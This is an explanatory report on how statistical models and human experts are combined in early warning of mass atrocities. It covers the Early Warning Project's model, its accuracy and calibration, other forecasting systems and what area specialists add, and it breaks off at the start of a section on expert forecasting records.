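# Combining statistical models and human expertise in early warning of mass atrocities

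## What atrocity early warning is and where people enter it

Atrocity early warning means estimating where large-scale, systematic violence against civilians may begin, early enough for someone to act. Governments, the United Nations, universities and human rights organisations all do this in some form. Many now begin with a statistical model that compares today's countries with those where mass violence broke out in the past, and estimates the probability that it will break out in each country today. These estimates are uncertain and come without an explanation, so people who know a country's politics have to interpret them, and others have to decide what to do.

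Researchers at Uppsala University found that massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher had recently pushed one-sided violence in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 (Akinwotu, 2026, *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II*). One-sided violence means deliberate attacks on civilians by governments or armed groups.

### Mass killing and onset

"Mass atrocity" has no formal legal definition. The term usually covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing, which makes mass atrocities hard to count and harder to forecast. The Early Warning Project, run jointly by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, therefore ranks the world's countries every year by their risk of a narrower category, mass killing. By its definition, a mass killing occurs when the deliberate actions of armed groups in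 a country cause the deaths of at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians there within a year or less, and the perpetrators targeted those civilians as members of a group. The perpetrators may be soldiers, rebels or militiamen. The victims may share an ethnicity, religion, political party or profession, or live in certain villages. Deliberate actions include forced starvation and forced relocation if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected them to cause widespread death.

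The project forecasts mass killing rather than genocide, partly because genocide in law requires an intent to destroy a group, which is hard to establish from outside. The Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that genocides are also too rare for a statistical model to find dependable patterns. Even when the political scientist Barbara Harff widened the concept to include the destruction of political groups, she found only 36 cases between 1955 and 1997.

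An onset is the start of a new episode of mass killing, not the continuation or escalation of an old one. Under the rules in the Early Warning Project's *Ongoing Mass Killing*, an episode ends only when killings of civilians in the target group stay below 100 for three consecutive years. Until then, the country's risk estimate is the chance that a different perpetrator starts killing or that the killing reaches a different group. Seven of the top 15 countries in the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) were in that position, including Sudan. A force already killing members of one community in Sudan could therefore kill ten times as many of them next year without it counting as an onset.

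Onsets are rare, occurring in about 1.4 percent of countries, or roughly two, in any given year. A forecaster who always answered "no" would be right about 99 times in 100 but would miss every onset. The conditions that precede mass killing, such as war, repression and instability, are far more common than mass killing itself, so most countries that look dangerous will not have an onset. Researchers also have not found a general pattern in the last steps towards violence. Hate radio preceded the genocide in Rwanda. But USIP's *Early Warning*, a chapter of the 2008 report by the Genocide Prevention Task Force, which advised the US government, noted many cases where pervasive hate speech led to no atrocities.

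### A yearly ranking and a warning

*Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities* (Woocher 2007) distinguishes two activities that people loosely call "early warning". A risk assessment is a periodic, global ranking of countries by characteristics that change slowly, and it produces a watch list. A warning comes from continuously monitoring the countries on that list, and is a message that a particular situation is escalating and that there is still time to act. Woocher added a third activity, communicating the results to decision-makers, without which the first two achieve little.

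Early warning starts with a ranking mostly for practical reasons. When Woocher wrote, the office of the UN's special adviser on genocide prevention had two full-time professional staff, who could not watch the whole world closely. A risk assessment also helps analysts interpret later reports. The same ambiguous reports should worry an analyst more if they come from a country with many long-term risk factors than if they come from one with few.

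The two also differ in timing and detail. The Early Warning Project's December 2025 ranking gave India a 7.5 percent chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, the fourth-highest estimate among 168 countries, according to The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*. That is high compared with the average two-year estimate of 1.6 percent in the previous year's assessment. But the estimate rests on data from 2024, and it does not identify a likely perpetrator, a threatened community, a district or a month. A warning has to supply most of those details. The most immediate warnings are text messages sent in real time by people who are themselves in danger.

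### A short history

Diplomats, intelligence analysts, regional specialists and human rights investigators gave the first warnings, reporting what they saw and what they feared would follow. Structural models, which estimate risk from slowly changing country characteristics, developed in the 1990s around the US government. A consortium of academics now known as the Political Instability Task Force began work in 1994, and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth started building models of mass killing at about the same time, according to The Dartmouth's *Spotlight on the Early Warning Project* (2024). From 1999, US intelligence staff also issued a classified Atrocities Watchlist, which drew on known risk factors and the judgement of regional experts.

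The Early Warning Project produced pilot assessments from 2013 and opened to the public in September 2015. Its *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* (2018) describes a revised model that added killings by non-state groups and lengthened the forecast from one year to two. In the 2010s the European Union's diplomatic service introduced a conflict early warning system that combines a statistical risk index with reviews by its own staff. Since 2018 researchers in Uppsala and Oslo have run VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which forecasts political violence month by month. Most recently, people in the field have begun to use language models to read reports and make forecasts. These are AI systems that learn from text and can summarise, translate, classify and answer questions.

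### Where people enter

An invented country, Talvara, can illustrate the process from statistical estimate to policy decision. In December it rises from 41st to 12th in a yearly risk ranking, with an estimated 6 percent chance of a new mass killing within two years. That estimate already depends on human judgment. Someone decided that 1,000 deaths in a year would count as a mass killing and that raids by a neighbouring army would not, and someone else scored last year's political murders in Talvara as systematic. An analyst at a foreign ministry finds that a coup attempt accounts for most of the rise. She also knows that the president postponed the election in August, which the data do not yet include. Her office sends two colleagues to conduct interviews for three weeks. They return with the name of a district and report that militia leaders have begun to call one community traitors, and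 that a mayor has twice persuaded the young men to go home. A committee reads four pages on these findings and has to choose between sending a mediator and waiting.

The first of these choices is what to predict, and it is also the least visible to the committee. The Early Warning Project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* acknowledges that there is no single right answer. The project says it leaves out killings by foreign armies because wars between states have been so rare since 1945 that they are hard to model, not because those killings matter less morally. As a result, neither the forecast nor the data behind it included the deaths that foreign militaries caused in Yemen.

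Two contributors to *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* by Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022) object to targets of this kind. Håvard Hegre, of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, finds the thresholds arbitrary. For fighting that involved a state in 2020, a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year narrowly includes Ethiopia's Tigray region and northern Nigeria but excludes Mali and Burkina Faso, though it is hard to argue that these were different kinds of conflict. Hegre would forecast the number of deaths in each coming month, whether or not violence is already under way, and let users apply their own thresholds. Clionadh Raleigh, who founded the conflict data organisation ACLED, goes further. Raleigh thinks that aid workers and officials mostly face low-level threats, that a global model of rare catastrophes gives them little they can use, and that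 the effort should go into detailed studies of individual conflicts. Such studies may well serve an organisation already working in Somalia, but they do not help anyone decide which quiet country to study in detail, as a ranking is meant to do.

Choosing and coding the data for a statistical model takes considerable judgement. The Early Warning Project uses more than 30 variables, all from public sources with long and nearly worldwide coverage. It leaves out dangerous speech because no dataset on it meets those conditions. Several of the variables come from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that relies heavily on ratings by country experts, so the model's estimate includes some expert opinion before an analyst sees it. In the 2018–19 assessment, Venezuela ranked 55th, with a risk between one and two percent, partly because one such rating judged that political killings there were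 not systematic. The Early Warning Project acknowledged that others might dispute this rating and that the opposite coding would have raised the estimate.

People also have to decide whether a mass killing has happened, and any score for a model's accuracy depends on these decisions. For South Sudan between October 2017 and September 2018, ACLED counted 497 civilian deaths, which is under the threshold. A later study put deaths in the same period at 23,922. In its *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions*, Good Judgment Open, a platform where volunteers had been forecasting mass killings for the project, called this "beyond a close call" even if only a fraction of the violence fitted the definition. Where death tolls vary widely between sources, the Early Warning Project may ask experts to help decide.

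After the estimate is published, some readers assess the country themselves. Côte d'Ivoire rose to 11th in the 2018–19 ranking, with a 9 percent risk, after several years of stability and economic growth. Country experts repeatedly mentioned the presidential election due in 2020, which the model did not include. The museum's genocide prevention centre responded by planning a deeper assessment with fieldwork. Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025) is a more recent study of this kind, on northern Ethiopia. Ethiopia had been in the project's top ten for five years in a row.

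At the last point, when people decide what to do, a sound analysis can go unused. The Genocide Prevention Task Force asked US officials about the Atrocities Watchlist, and several could not recall hearing of it. Those who knew it mostly thought it accurate but said it rarely pointed to anything they were not already worried about.

### From a signature to a second analysis

"Human-in-the-loop" is the usual name for arrangements in which people review, correct or approve a system's output before anyone uses it. *Harnessing the potential of human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence for risk anticipation* (2023), a brief from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes it as combining machine learning with human intelligence. That description is broad enough to cover both an official who initials a computer-generated list before it goes to the minister and a reviewer who checks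 the inputs for errors and can move a country up or down the list if she records why.

In other arrangements, people make their own forecasts. At its launch, the Early Warning Project ran a pool of experts who put probabilities on questions such as whether a new mass killing would begin in Yemen before 2016. Jay Ulfelder, one of the project's leaders, explained in *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015) that the team did not merge these forecasts mathematically with the model's. It used the pool to respond to news between annual data updates, which the model could not do. The Atrocities Watchlist instead combined risk factors and expert opinion in a single product. The plan in Côte d'Ivoire amounted to a second analysis that used the statistical result for little more than choosing the destination.

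These arrangements are all called "human in the loop", but they differ in what the person contributes. The official who signs off may add accountability but adds no information. The field team adds a great deal of information, but no institution could afford one for each of 168 countries. When an institution says its system keeps a human in the loop, it is worth asking what that person knows that is not in the model, and whether she has the time and authority to change the result.

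### A missed onset and a false alarm

A warning system can fail by missing an onset or by raising an alarm that no onset follows, and the two failures harm different people. When a system misses an onset, civilians suffer and many die. Governments also have to act later, at greater expense and risk, because the cheaper forms of prevention are no longer available. Before Kenya's election of December 2007, most analysts expected some violence, but none foresaw its scale or speed, and policymakers had to improvise a response without plans or funds set aside.

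A false alarm damages the credibility of the people who raised it and uses up analysts' time and officials' attention that another country may have needed. It also hurts civilians in the next country, because officials take the warning about them less seriously. Most warnings are false alarms. In a 2020 test, the Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* counted about twenty false alarms for every onset when it flagged all countries at 4 percent risk or above, while a list of each year's 30 highest-risk countries still missed about a third of onsets. Talvara, at 6 percent, would most likely have had no mass killing. If the committee sent its mediator and nothing happened, nobody could be sure whether the mediator had prevented anything.

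As the task force observed in USIP's *Early Warning*, people whose job is to warn tend to warn too much because they will be blamed for a surprise, and their readers learn to discount the warnings. Some officials would rather not be warned, because inaction is easier to defend if they were never told. People also have to choose the threshold for a warning. A lower threshold catches more onsets but raises more false alarms, and statistics cannot settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one onset. The Early Warning Project uses 4 percent because that tends to match the length of its top-30 list.

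## What the statistical models produce and how often they are right

The Early Warning Project bases its yearly list and its 4 percent threshold on a single statistical model. For each of 168 countries, the model estimates the probability that a new mass killing will begin there within a two-year period. Other systems forecast different outcomes, such as how many people will die in fighting in a given month, and make different kinds of errors.

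### From country data to a probability

The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* lists 38 variables from about a dozen sources. Some are basic facts about a country, such as its population, infant mortality and years since independence. Others record violence, including battle deaths, coup attempts in the past five years and mass killings already under way. Many describe repression or exclusion, such as whether the government bans parties or censors the press, or whether people in some regions have fewer civil liberties than people elsewhere. The data cover many years and nearly every country, which is essential because mass killings are too rare for a pattern to show up in a smaller record.

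The modellers arrange these data in rows, one for each country and year. A row holds that year's values and a 1 if a mass killing began in the next two years, or a 0 if none did. A logistic regression turns the values in a row into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of an onset within two years, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The values x₁ to xₖ are the country's scores on the k variables, and the coefficients b₁ to bₖ are the weights on those variables. The constant b₀ is the value of z when all the scores are zero. The sum z can be any number, and the formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

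Each variable changes the estimate by multiplying the odds, p / (1 − p). If the coefficient for a recent coup attempt were 0.7, an attempt would multiply a country's odds by e^0.7, or about two. Talvara, the invented country with an estimate of 6 percent, would have been at about 3 percent before its coup attempt. In a calm country at 0.1 percent, the same event would raise the estimate only to 0.2 percent. Large jumps therefore happen mostly in countries where the other variables already indicated higher risk.

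An ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that best fit the historical record. With more than 30 variables and so few onsets, it would also fit accidents of history that will not recur. The elastic net guards against this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. The computer looks for the values of b that minimise:

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ [α Σⱼ |bⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ bⱼ²]

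The part before λ measures how badly the model fits. It grows when the model gives a low probability to an onset that happened or a high probability to one that did not. N is the number of rows, i stands for one row, yᵢ is the 1 or 0 in that row, pᵢ is the model's probability of an onset in that row, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rest is the penalty, in which j stands for one variable. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets the size of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it depends on the coefficients' absolute values and how much on their squares.

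The lasso penalises the absolute sizes of coefficients, which pushes some of them to zero, so those variables drop out of the model. Penalising squares instead shrinks coefficients without removing them and spreads the weight across variables that move together. Mixing in even a small share of the squared penalty prevents the erratic results that the lasso can give when variables are extremely correlated, according to *An Introduction to glmnet*, the guide to a software package for fitting such models. This matters here because censorship, limits on free discussion and repression of civil society tend to rise and fall together. For the same reason, a zero coefficient does not show that a variable is irrelevant, since another variable may carry the same information.

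Factors associated with higher risk include a large population, a history of mass killing, high infant mortality, recent coup attempts, many battle deaths, and unequal civil liberties between regions. These factors are not necessarily causes. For example, the model assigns a higher risk to countries that have not ratified an optional protocol to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but the Early Warning Project warns that persuading them to ratify it would not necessarily prevent atrocities.

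Until 2016 the project averaged three models. The first emphasised the kind of regime, drawing on Barbara Harff's work. The second used forecasts of coups and civil wars as signs of threats to the ruling elite, and the third was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* reports that when the team tried several methods on data from later years than those used for fitting, the elastic net compared well with the alternatives, including an average, and was easier to interpret, although averages usually beat single models. An analyst can trace Talvara's rise to a coup attempt by reading the coefficients. The team chose a two-year forecast partly to give governments time to plan and partly because onsets are less rare in a longer window.

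### Thirty-three onsets in 4,169 country-years

In 2020 Vincent Bauer, a data consultant to the Early Warning Project, applied that year's version of the model to every year from 1994, as if the project had been running all along. This produced 4,169 estimates, each for one country in one year, over a period with 33 onsets. For 21 of the 33 onsets, the top-30 lists from the two years before included the country. The model gave no estimate for three of the 12 misses, Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, because data were missing.

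The estimates averaged 8 percent for cases where an onset followed within two years and 3 percent for other cases. Bauer also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an onset has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The model scored 0.85 overall, and between 0.75 and 0.95 in shorter periods.

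A model can rank risks well and still produce many false alarms. At the 4 percent threshold, the model flagged about seven in ten onsets in advance (71 percent recall), but only about one in twenty of its flags was correct (about 5 percent precision). The project publishes these percentages without the counts behind them, so most of the counts in the table are reconstructions that assume 26 yearly lists and count each onset as one case.

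| Rule | Onsets caught | Onsets missed | False positives | Correct "no" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 0 | 33 | 0 | 4,136 | 99% |
| Flag estimates of 4 percent or more | about 23 | about 10 | about 440 | about 3,700 | about 89% |
| Flag the 30 highest each year | 21 | 12 | about 760 | about 3,380 | about 82% |

Accuracy here is the share of all answers that were correct. The rule that never flags a country gets the best score, because nearly all of the 4,169 cases are easy ones in which no mass killing began. A developer who maximised accuracy would therefore adopt that rule. A false alarm lowers accuracy as much as a missed mass killing does, and a model can only catch onsets by raising some false alarms.

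The false positives are the least certain figures in the table. The 4 percent threshold and the top-30 list flag about as many countries, so the two lower rows should be more similar than they are. The difference probably arises because each forecast covers two years, so a single onset can count as a correct prediction for two consecutive yearly forecasts. Counted that way, the 21 onsets account for up to 42 of about 780 places on the lists, or roughly 5 percent, which agrees with the published precision. This method would also put the false positives at the 4 percent threshold well above 440.

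Precision is low mainly because onsets are so rare. If r is recall, π the base rate and f the share of uneventful cases that the model flags, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With the table's figures, r is 0.71, π is 0.008 and f is about 0.11, which gives a precision of 0.05. The model wrongly flags only about 11 percent of uneventful cases, but there are 125 of those for every onset, so false alarms far outnumber hits. For half of its flags to be right at the same recall, the model could raise only about 23 false alarms in 26 years, or less than one a year across some 160 countries. No political forecaster is likely to manage that. Bauer found no threshold at which hits outnumbered false positives, and a threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of onsets pushed precision below 5 percent.

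Still, a flagged country was roughly six times as likely to have an onset as a country picked at random, which would have one about 0.8 percent of the time. Some false positives were also countries that had an onset later. Because the variables change slowly, the model tends to mark periods of about five years as dangerous, and a flag raised three years before an onset counts as a mistake. A precision of 5 percent is far too low to justify sending troops, but it is much easier to accept if a flag leads an analyst to spend a week on a country.

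The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting, because the team chose its variables and method in 2017, when it already knew about most of the 33 onsets. In *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025) warn that scores come out too high when information from the future slips into a model's training, or when the test period contains few onsets. Refitting the model as the test moved forward helps with the first problem, but it doesn't address the choices made in 2017. The 26 years in Bauer's test help with the second.

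### Whether 6 percent means 6 percent

A model could rank every country correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for example if its probabilities were all twice too high. The 2024–25 assessment allows a rough check of calibration. Its average two-year estimate is 1.6 percent, and about 1.4 percent of countries see an onset in any given year. The Early Warning Project describes the predicted number of onsets as similar to the historical number.

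But the average estimate of 1.6 percent covers two years, while the onset rate of 1.4 percent covers one. At that rate, about 2.8 percent of countries, or nearly five of 168, should have an onset in two years. The average estimate implies fewer than three. By this calculation, which is not the project's own, the estimates are more than 40 percent too low. The figures in the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–2020* were more consistent, with an average two-year estimate of 2 to 3 percent and a yearly rate of just over 1 percent.

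Whether the average estimate looks too high or too low depends on the period used for the base rate. The back-test had 33 onsets in 4,169 country-years, which is 0.8 percent a year or 1.6 percent over two years, the same as the average estimate for 2024–25. The figure of 1.4 percent presumably covers a longer period that includes the surge of mass killings around the end of the Cold War. The recent estimates therefore fit the onset rate of the past three decades, but would be too low if onsets returned to their earlier pace. In the back-test itself, the average estimate was around 3 percent, almost double the actual rate.

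A match between the average estimate and the overall rate of onsets would not prove that the individual probabilities are right, especially the high ones. Only four countries had estimates above 10 percent in 2024–25, and at that rate it would take 25 years to collect 100 such forecasts. About ten of them would be followed by a new mass killing if the true risk were 10 percent, and about five if it were 5 percent, but chance alone could produce either result at either level of risk. Sierra Leone's estimate stayed above 10 percent from 1994 to 2003 and reached 25 percent, yet no new mass killing began. With a 10 percent risk in each two-year period, five successive periods would pass without an onset 59 percent of the time (0.9^5), so those ten years are weak evidence that the estimates were wrong.

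An analyst can therefore rely more on how Talvara's 6 percent compares with other countries' estimates than on the number itself. The estimate is nearly four times the average risk, but nobody has the data to tell whether the true chance is 4 percent or 8 percent.

### The record since 2020

The Early Warning Project still lists an updated accuracy test as forthcoming, so for now there is only a short list of new cases. The project's *State of the World* (2023) reports that no mass killing began in 2022. Its *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) records two more onsets: killings of non-Arab civilians in Darfur by the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia, and killings by Islamist militants in Burkina Faso. The project's list of continuing episodes also includes the killing of Tigrayans in Ethiopia from 2020 and of opponents of military rule in Myanmar from 2021. These four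 onsets from 2019 to 2023 are too few to revise any of the percentages.

These cases also show how much a model's score depends on the coding rules. Well before 2023, the Rapid Support Forces were already the main perpetrators in Darfur, with the support of the Sudanese state. When they went to war with the army in April 2023, the project classed them as a non-state group and so counted their killings as a new onset. A model that ranked Sudan highly would be scored as correct, even though many people in Darfur faced the same killers as before.

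The team dates an onset to the first year in which a campaign killed more than 100 civilians, even if it passed 1,000 deaths only later. It therefore dated the Burkina Faso onset to 2019 but did not record the episode until 2024, so Bauer's test could not have counted it. Anyone who repeated the test today would compare the same forecasts with a different list of onsets.

### Forecasting deaths instead of onsets

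The European Union's Global Conflict Risk Index estimates the risk of violent conflict, a broader target than mass killing. It covers 140 countries and forecasts up to four years ahead, using 22 variables that its developers chose from published research and interviews with EU conflict specialists. Science4Peace's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning* describes how the index multiplies the probability of violent conflict by its likely intensity, measured in deaths. Its main score combines fighting that involves a government, fighting between other armed groups, and one-sided violence against civilians. The threshold for a conflict is 25 deaths in a calendar year, far below the 1,000 needed for a mass killing.

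Multiplying probability by intensity gives more weight to places where a conflict would be very deadly, but the resulting score is harder to interpret than a probability. In a simplified version, a 50 percent chance of 200 deaths and a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths would both score 100. A diplomat might respond very differently to those two situations, so anyone using the index for atrocity prevention needs the probability and the intensity separately, as well as the estimate for one-sided violence.

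Håvard Hegre, who leads the forecasting system VIEWS, prefers monthly forecasts of deaths, partly because thresholds are arbitrary. In his essay for Zapata and colleagues, he also argues that yes-or-no models waste information. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year, Mali and Burkina Faso fell into the same category as Algeria and Namibia in 2020. The first two were plainly more violent, but a model trained on those labels cannot learn from the difference.

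Forecasting the number of deaths also makes it easier to see how far off a model was. Suppose 1,000 people die in a month when one model forecast 200 deaths and another forecast 900. If the models had forecast only whether deaths would reach 1,000, both would have been wrong, and their developers could not have told which was better. A forecast can also give probabilities for several death tolls, for instance a 5 percent chance of more than 1,000 deaths, a 50 percent chance of more than 500 and a 95 percent chance of more than 100. Developers can update the forecasts every month as new conflict data arrive.

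Hegre concedes that such models are much harder to build and maintain, but sees few drawbacks for users. There do seem to be drawbacks for people concerned with atrocities. The number of deaths does not distinguish soldiers killed in battle from villagers killed for their ethnicity. And a model that is good at forecasting next month's deaths in a continuing war may be poor at predicting the rare jump from almost none to thousands, which is the purpose of an onset forecast.

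When Hegre wrote, VIEWS forecast only whether deaths would pass a threshold. It now forecasts the number of deaths each month, up to three years ahead. For 2026, its central estimates for fighting that involves a government include 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories and 4,300 in Sudan (Peace Research Institute Oslo [PRIO], 2025). The estimate for Sudan had more than doubled in a month, and a yearly ranking cannot show changes that quickly.

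The 2026 forecast for those three countries together was about half the number of deaths already recorded in 2025 when PRIO published it. The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 explains part of the drop. The central estimate also averages over possible futures, including some in which the wars end, so it will be too low wherever a war continues. PRIO acknowledges that the forecasts tend to underestimate deaths. It later reported that battle-related deaths worldwide rose from 188,000 in 2024 to 245,000 in 2025. Nobody can score the 2026 forecasts until that year's deaths have been counted.

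PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. These results are hard to compare with the Early Warning Project's two-thirds, because the Early Warning Project has a harder task, in which the continuation of an existing mass killing never counts as a success. Most major wars last more than a year, so repeating the previous year's list of the ten deadliest countries would also do fairly well. VIEWS would have to do better than that to show that the model adds something.

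The headline figures from VIEWS also leave out massacres that happen outside fighting with a government. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) addresses this with a neural network, a model that learns its own patterns from large amounts of data. The model forecasts one-sided violence as well as the two kinds of fighting for each of the next 36 months, in map squares about 55 kilometres wide. For each square, it estimates the probability and scale of violence. It also generates many possible outcomes instead of one, so that users can see a small chance of very severe violence.

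The network learns to continue a series of monthly images in which each pixel shows the number of deaths from violence in one place. It uses no data on politics, population or the economy. In a test on Africa and the Middle East, with the last 36 months held back from training, it outperformed the best earlier models on all its tasks. Von der Maase points out that past violence was already the strongest predictor in existing systems, partly because it stands in for things nobody measures locally, such as a broken ceasefire or a sudden rise in ethnic tension. Forecasts this detailed could be more useful than a national probability to an aid organisation already working in a war zone, but they are less helpful in places where the killing has not started.

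### Where the data run out

The yearly rankings come out late because most of their data sources are published some months after the year they describe. The Early Warning Project published its estimates for 2024 and 2025 in December 2024, when nearly half of the forecast period had passed. The estimates used data from 2023, so they did not reflect the violence against protesters in Bangladesh in 2024 or the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria that December.

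More current data exist, but for fewer countries. Soltani and colleagues improved their forecasts of new armed conflicts by adding monthly counts of events such as arrests, censorship and declarations of martial law, which software had extracted from more than 120 million news articles. The articles cover only 64 countries, so a model that needed these counts could not rank the other hundred or so.

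Information is also scarcest in some of the places where the danger may be greatest. The project warns that its data may not reflect real conditions in Afghanistan, Myanmar, Ethiopia, North Korea and China's Xinjiang region, because information is scarce or governments keep observers out. When a source has no figure, the model may produce no estimate, as happened before the onsets in Syria. A wrong figure is worse in one respect, because the resulting estimate looks as reliable as any other. The model leaves out dangerous speech for every country because there is no suitable dataset.

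The project's definition of mass killing also excludes cross-border killing, so a country's estimate does not measure the danger from a neighbour's army. Besides the deaths in Yemen, this exclusion leaves out Russian forces' killing of civilians in Ukraine and civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. The project makes an exception only when the foreign group works closely with the government of the country where the victims live.

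Onsets in countries that have been at peace are probably the hardest to foresee. A history of mass killing and a high number of battle deaths both raise the model's estimate, and a peaceful country has neither. In the back-test, 55 percent of onsets, or about 18 of the 33, happened where another mass killing was already under way. Policymakers were presumably already watching most of those countries. The project has not published how many of the model's 21 hits came from the other 15 onsets, but the available figures are consistent with any number from four to 14. If the true number is close to four, the model's hits are mostly in countries where mass killing is already under way, and someone else has to identify the risk in other countries.

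## What area experts add, and how well they forecast on their own

People who know a peaceful country well are the most likely to notice danger there. Area experts may have information that is missing from the data, and they may also explain why violence might break out and what would prevent it. They answer for their judgements, which may make people in danger more willing to believe them. However, their probability estimates may still be less accurate than the model's.

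### Information, explanation and trust

In the summer of 2023, Sudanese activists told the British Parliament that a looming crisis in El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, was going unnoticed while Khartoum got far more attention. Just Security's *From Open-Source to All-Source* attributes this to El Geneina's lack of internet and telephone infrastructure. About a third of the world's people are still offline, and just ten languages account for more than three-quarters of internet users. An analyst abroad who finds no alarming posts from a district may therefore be unable to tell whether it is calm or its phone network is down, but someone with contacts there can find out.

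Local knowledge can also change how analysts interpret available data. For the year to June 2018, ACLED attributed 1,401 civilian deaths in Nigeria to "Fulani Ethnic Militia", which looks like a mass killing. Zapata's *GJO Closing July 1 2017-June 30 2018* reports that the Early Warning Project asked several Nigeria specialists about these deaths. They agreed that much of the violence consisted of small, separate conflicts between herders and farmers. The project found no evidence of a coordinated campaign and recorded no mass killing.

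These cases show that specialists know things that are missing from the data, but not how often their warnings are right, because people remember El Geneina and nobody keeps a list of the towns where activists feared violence and nothing happened.

Experts can also offer explanations. A committee can do little with the model's figure of 6 percent for Talvara, but it can act on the news that a mayor has twice persuaded young men to go home. The model's coefficients cannot replace that news, because they measure associations, not causes. However, an explanation is harder to check than a forecast. Suppose the analyst thinks the mayor is holding back an attack, the committee supports him, and the district stays calm. She may be right, but the district would also have stayed calm if nobody had been planning an attack.

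Chiara De Franco of the University of Southern Denmark studied seven conflicts that escalated into mass atrocities. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, she concludes that a warning depends heavily on closeness and trust between the people who give it and the people who receive it. The most effective warners were often experienced officials who knew whom to approach and when. The recipients she studied were governments and international organisations, so her research does not test whether a family would leave home sooner on a neighbour's word than on a ranking from Washington, though that may well be true.

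Experts are also less accountable in practice than the argument assumes. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* points out that many analysts inside and outside government make vague forecasts without numbers. Such forecasts are hard to assess. For example, no outcome can disprove a forecast that serious violence "cannot be ruled out." The Early Warning Project's model, by contrast, has a published count of misses and false alarms.

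### Raleigh's objection to global models

In her essay for Zapata and colleagues, Clionadh Raleigh argues for studying individual conflicts because conflict adapts to the politics around it and so has no general rules for a model to learn. Violence becomes part of how institutions work where the state has a monopoly on force, and it fragments where a national government encourages rivalry among local leaders. Some politicians keep armed groups on retainer, and several unrelated conflicts can be going on in one country at once. A shortage of ammunition, a wrong turn or the weather may determine whether a particular attack happens. On this view, a modeller who fits one formula to national data from every country wrongly assumes that conflict works the same way everywhere.

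Raleigh has since become blunter, urging her field in ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025) to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". She was objecting to forecasts one to 30 years ahead, especially of new wars. She accepts short-term warnings based on observed patterns, which ACLED issues through its own Conflict Alert System. Her example of a useless prediction is the death or overthrow of Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, which people forecast for nearly 30 years. One or the other was bound to happen eventually, so a forecast was useful only if it got the timing right.

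She wants analysts to ask who controls the risk of violence, what those people want, whether they can carry it out and what stands in their way. That means finding out whether someone important has just lost his job, or whether a party has ties to militias in a key region. In her view, analysts have to rely on local people to understand how a minor event can have major consequences. In Talvara, questions like these would lead an analyst to the militia leaders and the mayor.

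Raleigh is surely right that conflicts vary, but her conclusion about models is too strong. If risk factors meant something different in every country, the Early Warning Project's model would have ranked past cases no better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.85. A regression can work if certain conditions go with mass killing on average, even if the reasons differ from case to case. An insurer can tell that young drivers crash more often without knowing why any one of them will. The average may still be badly wrong for a particular country, and an analyst couldn't tell this from the model's output.

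Raleigh also complains that nobody has ever predicted anything surprising about actual conflict zones. This complaint is harder to dismiss, since more than half of the onsets in the project's back-test happened where another mass killing was already under way. But PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* offers some evidence against her. Competitors had to forecast changes in the number of deaths, so knowing that a war would continue did not help them. Their models forecast these changes some months ahead better than a baseline model did, although PRIO expects a limit to how good such forecasts can get.

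Modellers also defend global rankings by describing how institutions choose countries without them. Jay Ulfelder told The Monkey Cage that organisations often rely on individual experts or on lists drawn up in staff meetings. Such lists will probably favour countries that the staff know or that are in the news. The Early Warning Project observed in its 2018–19 assessment that prevention also tends to come second when officials face several wars at once. A model applies the same variables to every country, including those where no staff member has worked. In *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, Ulfelder (2011) gave the example of officials who worry about mass killing in a country but make no plans because they do not expect it soon. A high or rising estimate from a model with a good record might make them reconsider.

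Specialists cannot easily produce a comparison like this themselves. The Sentinel Project (2012), a genocide-prevention organisation, noted that qualitative assessments by different experts are difficult to compare. If one specialist sees a "serious risk" in Talvara and another sees a "serious risk" in a neighbouring country, a reader cannot tell which risk is greater, and the specialists may never have studied each other's country.

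### The forecasting record

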